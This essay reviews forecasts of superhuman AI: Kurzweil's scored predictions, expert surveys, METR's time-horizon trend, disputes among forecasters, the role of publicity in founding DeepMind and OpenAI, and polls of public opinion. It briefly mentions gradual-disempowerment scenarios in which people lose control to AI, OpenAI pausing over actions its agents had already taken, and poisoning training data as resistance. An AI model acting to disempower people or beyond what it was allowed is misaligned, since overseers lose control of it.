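Nobody has made that measurement yet, so forecasters rely on trends in what AI can do and on the judgement of people who follow the field. People have been making such forecasts for sixty years, so some can now be checked.

### The record so far

Good's forecast for 2000 and Yudkowsky's for 2021 both failed. Vinge's, for some time between 2005 and 2030, has four years left. He named calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and someone who always predicts a thing "in thirty years" can never be proved wrong. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh examined five well-known predictions, beginning with the one from the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field, and concluded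 that experts are generally overconfident.

A handful of forecasts is too few to judge anyone's method by. Kurzweil has supplied far more, because his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009 and 2019 in detail. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 of them entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", which makes 86%. Stuart Armstrong didn't trust the ratings he found online, so for *Assessing Kurzweil* he recruited nine volunteers to score the predictions from true to false on a five-point scale. A second group did the same through a volunteering site called Youtopia. In 2020 another 34 volunteers scored the predictions for 2019, with results that appear in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

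| Who scored | Year predicted | Predictions counted | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2%, plus 12% "partially correct" |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Volunteers in 2020 | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

Much of the gap between Kurzweil's assessment and the volunteers' comes from vague wording. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct because people carried smartphones in jacket pockets and wore small iPods on blouses. He marked "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" correct by counting cameras and music players as portable computers. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. He got close to a dozen by including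 the printer on the desk, and added that a chip with several cores contains several computers.

The number of predictions is just as flexible. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* records an earlier count in which Kurzweil found 108 predictions in the book and scored 102, or 94%, as entirely or essentially correct. One passage predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true. The passage is a miss if it counts as one prediction and scores 50% if it counts as two. A forecaster can also raise his score by predicting faster chips separately for laptops, phones and supercomputers, though these are nearly the same prediction.

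Kurzweil's label "essentially correct" covers predictions that he expected to come true within a year or two. He defends it with a scene from his own film, in which a computer fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. In that case he would lose his $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor but would still consider his vision essentially correct, because Kapor thinks a machine will take far longer than four extra years to pass, if one ever does. This is a fair defense of a forecast that something will happen within decades, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to know the year.

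The scores volunteers gave Kurzweil's predictions aren't bad for specific claims made ten years ahead, and Armstrong called him an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. But nobody has scored a rival who made equally bold claims in 1999, so it's hard to say how good 30% or 42% is. Kurzweil did worst when he predicted things other than the price of computing. The New Atlantis quotes his forecast of "continued economic expansion" for 2009, a year of deep recession. The five predictions for 2019 that every volunteer called false were all about virtual reality and simulated touch.

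Some of his failed predictions came true later. When Fortune (2017) asked him for one he got wrong, he named self-driving cars by 2009, and such cars now carry paying passengers in several cities. If he is usually too early, his date of 2029 for human-level AI should be moved later, by an amount that depends on whether his errors grow with the length of the forecast. He has held to 2029 since 1999, when it was 30 years away. The date becomes 2039 if he is always a decade early, or 2059 if everything takes twice as long as he expects.

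### What forecasters expect now

Four groups produce most of the forecasts that people quote. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. It released its fourth round in September 2026, though the answers date from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, and 10% replied. The Forecasting Research Institute polls a standing panel of experts, as well as superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting contests. It published their latest answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Metaculus combines volunteers' forecasts on its website. The AI Futures Project, a small group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published its newest estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland,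 Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

| Forecasters | Who answered, and when | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, tasks | 1,580 researchers across the survey, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2042 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Same survey | People could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply | 50% chance by 2098 |
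| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% chance before 2100; median 2050 if it happens |
| Metaculus | About 1,900 volunteers, July 2026 | One system passes a set of tests that includes a long conversation and assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | Its own forecasters, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

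The two AI Impacts dates ought to agree, but they are 56 years apart. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation better and more cheaply. Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap, because AI Impacts defines both milestones by what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. It asked different participants about each milestone, so no one necessarily gave inconsistent answers, but groups drawn from the same pool shouldn't differ by half a century. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts is unsure why they do. Perhaps people who hear "task" imagine something like an exam question, and people who hear "occupation" imagine a surgeon or a judge. Anyone who quotes 2042 as the opinion of AI researchers should also quote 2098.

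The forecasts have at least become earlier with each survey. For tasks, the date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. For occupations, it fell from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 and then 2098. The surveys therefore give better evidence of a shift in researchers' expectations than of the year human-level AI will arrive. The latest round also predates the developments of 2025 and 2026, and it probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on.

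Newer surveys give earlier dates but have other weaknesses. In October 2026 the website Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. It defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. About 22% of the researchers said AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% in three to five. But 52% also said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. So at least 18% said both that AGI requires a breakthrough and that it already exists or will within about five years. Some may think the breakthrough has already happened, and others may have answered each question without considering their previous answer.

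### From a median to a probability

The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it does. Their chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore half of 80%, or roughly 40%. Headlines usually reduce this to "experts expect AGI in 2050", which is wrong because the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, some time after 2050. The superforecasters' conditional median is slightly earlier, at 2047.

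Even the 40% is only approximate, because each figure is the median of many people's answers, and the median of a product needn't equal the product of the medians.

| Panellist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 32% |

The first two medians match the Institute's, but this panel's median chance of AGI by 2050 is 32%. If B and C swapped their answers in the middle column, that median would be 47.5%. An exact figure requires multiplying each panellist's two answers together and then taking the median of the products.

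The experts may also be too cautious. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) says recent benchmark results suggest that the Institute's median expert substantially underestimates progress. Forecasters who expected AI sooner have predicted benchmark results better, at least over a single year. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews the project's public survey for 2025, in which the typical forecaster expected machines to be better than people at every cognitive task by 2030. As a group, these forecasters were about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on public attention. People who choose to answer such a survey are hardly typical, and a year of accurate benchmark forecasts doesn't show that the 2030 date is right.

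### How METR measures progress

Forecasters can also measure what AI does and extend the trend. METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has built the best-known measure. It has skilled people carry out a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then has an AI model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. For a task that takes a person time t, the chance of success p is

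p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h and b come from the model's results. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. It describes the length of the task for a person, not how long the model works on it.

The number b controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose b is 1 and the 50% horizon is 12 hours. The model then succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks that take about seven minutes. An employer who gave it tasks that take a person 12 hours, or a day and a half of work, could expect it to fail about half of them.

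| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and a correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. The last two come from later reports by METR and Anthropic. In the January figures, the horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) settled on a doubling time of four months or slightly more.

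METR says that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50% lies beyond the data, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. One more success or failure on a long task can then change the estimate a great deal. Longer tasks would help but are expensive to make, because METR needs a skilled person to spend a month on a task to confirm that it takes a month.

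Forecasters argue at length about the doubling time, but it shifts the dates by only a few years. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 7.4 doublings from 12 hours. Counting from February 2026, models would reach it in late 2027 if the horizon doubles every 89 days and in early 2030 if it doubles every 196. A task that takes one person a hundred working years is 14 doublings away, which gives mid-2029 or 2033. Anyone who expects the trend to continue at either of these rates should expect enormous changes well within decades. The main dispute is about whether the trend will continue and what a very long horizon would mean.

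### What longer tasks can't show

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite way to tell success from failure, because otherwise nobody could score them. They say little about work where the hard part is deciding what to do. The scale also ends at human ability. It measures tasks by how long they take a person, so a task that no person could do has no length. A model could have a horizon of a hundred years and still do everything at the level of a competent engineer with a great deal of time. (That might be enough to transform the world, but it isn't the same as outperforming the best humans.)

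Forecasters therefore have to guess which horizon corresponds to the event they care about. The AI Futures Project uses a milestone it calls the automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. Kokotajlo used to think this required an 80% horizon of three years. In April he lowered that to one year, a judgment based on how much Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier.

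By August the group was openly dissatisfied with the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted that they didn't know which horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, they count the gain as 0.5, and they extrapolate from how quickly that gain doubles. This speedup is closer to what they want to know, but much harder to measure than success on a timed task.

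AI's time horizon grew from tasks of a few minutes in 2023 to tasks that fill more than a working day in early 2026, so anyone who expects progress to stop soon needs a reason. This trend doesn't show what would happen after AI reached human level, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats as a separate question. Progress might level off near the human level or continue to systems that outperform whole organisations of people across most fields, and the paper examines frictions that could slow or stop it on the way.

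### Is it a dispute about facts?

Fisher and Severini argue that people disagree about the future of AI mainly because they make different assumptions about history and technology. They divide people into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to transform society, and "skeptics". Weak skeptics, such as Modis, will forecast the distant future but fit a different curve. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that such forecasts are meaningful or worth the effort. Acemoglu deliberately limited his own estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years.

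They say everyone in the dispute has to answer three questions that science can't settle: whether a non-biological intelligence can exist and whether people would recognise it, how far ahead anyone can forecast technology, and whether innovations will come faster than the bottlenecks that hold them up. People expect stagnation, steady progress or a singularity depending on their answer to the last question.

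They also suspect that expert surveys merely repeat what Singularitarians already believe. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil but relied on surveys of experts who may have absorbed them. In Müller and Bostrom's survey from 2012 and 2013, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2040 to 2050. Only 31% of the people contacted replied, and Fisher and Severini calculate that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had organised.

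AI Impacts' broader sample gives this suspicion some support. In 2016 its respondents put the date at 2061, a decade or two later than Müller and Bostrom's respondents had, though the survey's definition was also more demanding. But by the end of 2024 the broader sample's forecast had moved to 2042, where the supposedly biased sample's had been twelve years earlier. Either Singularitarian ideas spread through the whole field, or the early enthusiasts had noticed something that others saw later. The largest shift, 12 years, came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, just after ChatGPT appeared, so new evidence probably contributed.

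Evidence can also help answer the three questions more than Fisher and Severini suggest. The forecasts in the table above require a machine only to do certain work, not to have real understanding. The volunteers judged Kurzweil's twenty-year predictions less accurate than his ten-year ones, which is some evidence about how far ahead people can forecast. Whether bottlenecks outpace innovations depends on costs and rates, which people can measure, though nobody has yet done so well for AI research.

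### Forecasts that moved both ways

The best test of Fisher and Severini's argument is whether measurements change forecasters' minds. The AI Futures Project has repeatedly and publicly changed its mind. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, placed an intelligence explosion in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said at the time that Kokotajlo's median forecast had already slipped to 2028, that other members expected it later, and that readers might think of the scenario as a fast one, at about the 80th percentile.

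That December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less in the meantime. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the new model's central dates as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reports that Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, said many people had also pushed back their forecasts as they realised how uneven AI's abilities were.

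The forecasts then moved earlier again. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his estimate for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, citing METR's new measurements and the latest models. On 10 November Lifland and colleagues announced that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows the work. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would prefer using only AI researchers to using the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had given it only a 50% chance before 2029.

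The main reason was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

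This is hard to reconcile with the idea that forecasts depend mainly on a philosophy of history, since Kokotajlo's philosophy presumably didn't change three times in a year. He and his colleagues lengthened their forecasts when AI looked less helpful to researchers and shortened them when it looked more helpful, as forecasters should. But their record also gives a reason to doubt the newest date, because a model that predicted November's developments so poorly may do just as poorly with next year's.

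The agreement among the methods in the November forecast is also weaker evidence than it seems. Simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but several use figures that Anthropic reported about itself, and others start from the same 1.7-times speed-up, so one error could affect many of them. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He thinks some people are overreacting to the report, and that many of them should have changed their forecasts months earlier.

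Fisher and Severini's account better explains why other forecasters' estimates remain so different. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply roughly 40% by 2050 for a similar and arguably easier milestone, since their AI has to beat only the 90th-percentile professional. Different definitions can't account for a gap of more than twenty years. The November report can't explain it either, because the AI Futures Project expected such AI much sooner than the Institute's experts even before the report came out. Both groups can see the published trends, but the AI Futures Project treats them as a guide to the next few years, while the Institute's experts apparently expect obstacles that the trends don't show.

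### Possible, probable or inevitable

There is strong evidence that superhuman AI is possible within decades. Fewer than 4% of the researchers in the Cybernews survey said that AGI could never be built, and even the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's fairly cautious experts imply a chance of about 40% by 2050. Anyone who rules it out before then has to identify an obstacle that will stop AI's rapid improvement and explain why more than twenty years of work won't remove it.

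Whether superhuman AI is probable depends on the milestone and the date. Roughly even odds by 2050 is a reasonable estimate for AI that matches good professionals at most intellectual work, because the main surveys fall on both sides of that estimate and the experts may be underestimating progress. Outperforming the best humans at nearly all such work is harder, so the odds should be somewhat lower, unless AI advances from the first milestone to the second very quickly. Arrival in 2027 or 2028 is a serious possibility that people should plan for, but the forecast of those dates depends heavily on one estimate of how fast one company is moving.

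The evidence doesn't support the claim that superhuman AI is inevitable. The Institute's experts leave a one-in-five chance that even AGI won't arrive this century. AI Impacts asked its participants to assume that scientific work continues without major disruption, and the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows that work. Neither forecast is evidence that its assumption will hold, and the people campaigning for a ban are trying to prevent that.

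## What publicity has done, and what the public thinks

Campaigners cite forecasts of superhuman AI to argue for preventing it, but investors have taken the same forecasts as a reason to fund it. DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the companies now closest to building such AI, both got early help from people who had spent years warning about it. Publicity may therefore have helped bring about what many of those people now fear.

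### How DeepMind found its first investor

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he had formed his expectations about AGI around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's popular book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He later wrote a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence* under Hutter. In 2010 he and Demis Hassabis needed money for a company that had no product and would try to build general intelligence. Blockworks reports that a prominent AI researcher told Hassabis his idea was "just nonsense".

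Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit. According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, which summarises Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, Legg introduced him there to Yudkowsky, who introduced the pair to Peter Thiel. The New York Times' *Ego, Fear and Money* reports that Hassabis found a chessboard in the living room at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco house. He talked to Thiel about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, which have the same value. Thiel agreed to meet all three founders the next day. That December his firm, Founders Fund, paid about $2.3 million for nearly half of DeepMind, valuing the company at roughly $5 million. Google bought it in 2014 for about £400 million.

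"I was preparing for that meeting for a year," Hassabis told the Times, as quoted by Business Insider. He had therefore picked Thiel out well before the party and might have reached him some other way. But Thiel was unusual among investors because he already took AGI seriously, and Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, credits Yudkowsky with a deep influence on Thiel's early AI investments. So the movement introduced Hassabis to an investor whose interest in AI it had helped to shape.

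### The warnings behind OpenAI

Elon Musk had also invested in DeepMind and tried to buy it before Google did. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's biography, suggests that Musk may have prompted Google's purchase by boasting about his investment to Larry Page, who ran Google at the time. In August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

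Sam Altman proposed the idea behind OpenAI to Musk in an email on 25 May 2015. He wrote that people almost certainly couldn't stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. A popular account of OpenAI's origin begins later, at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in July 2015. According to two guests interviewed by The New York Times, Musk and Page argued there about whether machines might replace people, and Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Altman, Musk and several others launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges.

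In a blog post that February, Altman also warned that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Eight years later, in a Twitter post that Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces, he wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

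### How much did publicity cause?

The introductions and the money are well documented. Altman's tribute to Yudkowsky is weaker evidence, because he wrote it long afterwards and probably enjoyed teasing a critic. His May 2015 email is better evidence, because he wrote it at the time for a private reader. It names Google as the problem and doesn't mention Yudkowsky. But a reader who had never heard that superhuman AI could be dangerous would have had less reason to care which company built it first.

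Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) answers the claim that Silicon Valley invented the fear of AI. It points out that the argument for this fear came from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and that philosophers and scientists endorsed it before technology billionaires did. We would expect that order if the argument influenced the billionaires, though it doesn't prove that it did.

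None of this shows what would have happened without the publicity. Google started its own neural-network group in 2011, and in 2012 a network from the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Neither depended on the Singularity Summit. Large companies would almost certainly have built bigger neural networks anyway, though they might have taken longer to aim at general intelligence or to turn a language model into a product as popular as ChatGPT. Publicity probably started the race earlier, but nobody can say by how much.

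Some people in the movement think this was still a good result, because the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI at least took the danger seriously. Legg told a LessWrong interviewer in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". They argue that without such founders, companies with no interest in the danger would have led the field. This is plausible, but each new laboratory that sets out to be safer than its rivals also puts more pressure on them to move faster. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of their concerns about safety, and their company is now one of OpenAI's strongest rivals.

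Whether the publicity served the people who spread it depends on whether it is judged by their earlier or later goals. The Singularity Institute, now MIRI, originally aimed to reach superhuman AI as fast as possible, but gave up that goal around 2003. The introduction to Thiel seven years later served the original goal.

### Predictions that change their own odds

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, distinguishes two events that most writers treat as one. A technological singularity is a threshold in what AI can do. A social singularity is a break in how society works, which people cause by acting as if the technological threshold were already under way or bound to come. It can happen before a technological singularity, or without one. Jedlička argues that people's responses to the prospect of such technology, such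 as founding a laboratory because a rival might reach superhuman AI first, could matter more than the technology itself.

Jedlička uses the term only for responses strong enough to redirect how people develop, deploy or govern AI, so protests and slow regulation don't qualify by themselves.

His explanation starts from the sociologist Robert Merton's account of a bank run as a self-fulfilling prediction. If customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Jedlička thinks that the idea of a technological singularity could instead defeat itself, by alarming people into preventing the singularity. He also allows that the warnings might fail, as Cassandra's did, and that the singularity might happen anyway.

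A simple model with invented numbers shows how each kind of feedback affects a forecast. Suppose a respected forecaster publishes a probability that superhuman AI will arrive by some date. If the forecast mainly attracts investors, the real chance is 20% plus half the published figure. If it mainly attracts opponents, the real chance is 60% minus half the published figure.

| Published forecast | Real chance if it attracts investors | Real chance if it attracts opponents |
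|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 60% |
| 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 80% | 60% | 20% |

In the world of opponents, a 60% forecast that would have been right if kept private becomes wrong when it is published. Only a forecast of 40% is still correct after people react to it. The economist Herbert Simon proved in 1954 that election forecasters can always find such a figure, provided that voters' reactions change smoothly with the forecast. But finding it requires knowing how strongly people will react, and nobody knows that for AI. The 40% forecast is also right in both worlds, so nobody could learn from its accuracy whether publishing it had made superhuman AI more or less likely.

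Jedlička developed the idea as an objection to scenarios of "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose control of the economy, culture and government to AI. He says the public has almost nothing to do in these scenarios. He expects resistance instead, and imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and money depend on AI, facing a bloc of people AI has displaced. His examples of early resistance include hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data, and the American screenwriters' strike of 2023.

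Past machine-breaking is evidence that people will resist a technology that threatens their living, but much weaker evidence that their resistance will redirect it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the early 1830s, but Jedlička himself notes that the direct effects were often short-lived.

The concept would also be more useful if Jedlička specified how much redirection counts as a social singularity. He accepts that the timing of social upheavals is very hard to foresee. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 redirected its work, but the company was reacting to things its agents had already done. The founding of OpenAI is a clearer case of anticipation, but it involved only a few people, and Jedlička's definition requires society to act.

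### Specialists or everyone?

Wider publicity had mixed results from the start. When the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses* appeared in 2012, the singularity was barely a fringe academic topic. Three years later, according to Sapience Project's *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, it was in headlines everywhere but had become more controversial. The paper also says that polarised opinions were confusing the public.

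In 2018 Seth Baum, who directs a think tank called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, published two papers on how the debate over superintelligence could go wrong. In *October Newsletter*, he writes that one lays out the problem and the other is "all about solutions".

Scepticism becomes a problem when its purpose is something other than finding out the truth. From the 1950s, tobacco companies promoted doubt about the link between smoking and cancer to avoid regulation, and fossil-fuel companies later did the same with global warming. Baum thought AI companies could copy them and would be good at it, because many of the people who understand the technology best have a stake in it, nobody can run an ordinary safety test on a machine that doesn't exist yet, and some of the companies own the platforms where people get their news. He found only hints of such a campaign in 2018, and he noted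 that companies could also do the opposite and express concern to look responsible and keep regulators away.

The companies have since behaved more as his second possibility describes. Several of their leaders now talk freely about catastrophe, and investors have stayed with them. This makes the comparison with tobacco less apt, since no cigarette company advertised the risk of cancer, but it doesn't show that the AI companies' concern is a tactic.

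Baum's paper on solutions, which Logan and Braga reprinted in their collection, begins with how hard it is to correct a false belief. In one kind of experiment, people read that volatile chemicals caused a fire, then learned that there were none. They could repeat the correction, but they still blamed the chemicals when they retold the story. Baum therefore prefers to stop false claims from spreading. He lists audiences roughly in order of importance: the groups that might build superintelligence, the bodies that fund and regulate them, the companies they work for, prominent commentators and, last, the general public. He thinks the public might matter less because private research drives the technology, but he warns that the best audience depends on a person's opportunities.

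His methods include teaching well-known speakers about the subject, steering journalists towards questions that are really open, and damaging the reputations of people who keep getting it wrong. His example of a clear error is the psychologist Steven Pinker's remark that, as far as Pinker knew, nobody was trying to build AGI, when a survey had found 45 projects doing so.

That example is fair, but Baum's definition of misinformation also covers claims that experts still disagree about and that will later be found false. On most questions about superintelligence, nobody can yet tell which claims those are. A campaign against the reputations of the misinformed could easily punish honest sceptics along with dishonest ones, and Baum advises using the method selectively.

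Like Baum, MIRI at first favoured specialists. For most of its history it did research and addressed people who might do such research themselves. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". In 2023 the institute turned to governments and the public, a change it announced early the next year. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that its staff had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments to stop.

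Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, gave a longer explanation. GPT-4 and its predecessor had impressed some of the staff more than they expected. The public had also surprised them. Yudkowsky's moratorium article in *Time* was the magazine's most visited page for a week. At a forum for US senators, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. Bourgon still considered the new plan "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan was even less likely to work.

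On 29 May 2024, MIRI (2024) named policymakers and their staff as its main audience. It also wanted to reach their advisers, especially those with national security experience, and the general public, because elected politicians try to please voters. It kept talking to technical people, mainly because they were best able to find faults in its arguments. It didn't expect to win over most recognised AI experts and didn't think it had to.

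MIRI chose to be blunt. "We do not want to shift the Overton window, we want to shatter it," it wrote. The Overton window is the range of policies that respectable people will discuss. MIRI's managers reasoned that other organisations already offered a milder version of the message, that audiences notice when someone is trying to manage their reactions, and that only the full message could justify measures as drastic as a worldwide halt. They decided against organising protests, staging demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, or making Yudkowsky more famous, but they planned a short book for general readers, which became *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

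One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed in a footnote to Bourgon's announcement. She thought MIRI was better at research than at public campaigning. She wanted it to produce technical arguments, backed by experiments where possible, for government scientists, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies. She expected little regulation within one to three years and thought persuading the companies would achieve more.

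Neither side can prove its case, and MIRI admitted that the effect of its interviews and articles was hard to measure. Some later events support Thiergart's view. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026 were the kind of audience she had in mind, and they asked for something their employers might accept. The Superintelligence Statement also gathered unusually broad support with wording much milder than MIRI's. On the other hand, MIRI's blunt demand for a total halt may have helped the milder campaign by making a conditional ban sound moderate, though nobody has tested this.

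### What people say when pollsters ask

MIRI's strategy relies on public opinion being able to move politicians, so it matters what the public thinks. Polls about superhuman AI measure at least three things that people tend to confuse: whether respondents believe it will come, whether it worries them, and whether they want anyone to build it.

In a Swiss study by the media researcher Michael Latzer, 45% of Swiss internet users said they believed in a future superintelligence, and 25% of regular ChatGPT users expected the technology to let people overtake biological evolution, according to the Swiss public broadcaster SRF. SRF gives no sample size, survey date or exact question. The question's wording matters because in German, as in English, to "believe in" something can mean expecting it to exist or having faith in it. Latzer worries that blind faith in algorithms could displace critical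 thinking, but the 45% may include people who expect a superintelligence and dread it.

*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, 2019) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults from June 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Respondents were asked about machines able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. The median respondent gave such machines a 54% chance of existing by 2028, but only 31% of respondents supported developing them, while 27% were opposed. About 12% expected the result to be extremely bad, possibly human extinction.

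In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned. A Pew Research Center survey in June 2025 found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, but someone could give that answer while thinking of job losses or fake videos rather than superintelligence.

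Campaigners commissioned two of the recent polls on whether anyone should build superintelligence. In January 2025 YouGov polled British adults for ControlAI, which wants to prohibit it. The Future of Life Institute surveyed American adults in the weeks before it released its statement that October.

| What it measures | Survey | Who answered, and when | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Latzer | Swiss internet users; SRF gives no date or number | Do they believe in a future superintelligence? | 45% do |
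| Belief | Zhang and Dafoe | 2,000 US adults, June 2018 | How likely are machines that outdo the median person at almost all economically relevant tasks by 2028? | Median 54% |
| Concern | YouGov | 20,810 US adults, April 2023 | How concerned are they that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth"? | 46% very or somewhat |
| Concern | Pew | 5,023 US adults, June 2025 | Does "the increased use of artificial intelligence" in daily life concern or excite them more? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited |
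| Support | Zhang and Dafoe | Same as above | Do they support developing such machines? | 31% support, 27% oppose |
| Support | YouGov for ControlAI | 2,344 British adults, January 2025 | Should the law forbid "smarter-than-human" AI? | 60% in favour |
| Support | Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | Should superhuman AI wait until "proven safe and controllable", or never come? | 64% chose one or the other |

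The Institute's 64% combines people who would welcome superhuman AI once someone has proved it safe with people who would never accept it. The figure is good evidence that the public doesn't want to rush, but not that most Americans want a permanent ban. The Institute also found that only 5% favoured the fast, unregulated development already under way.

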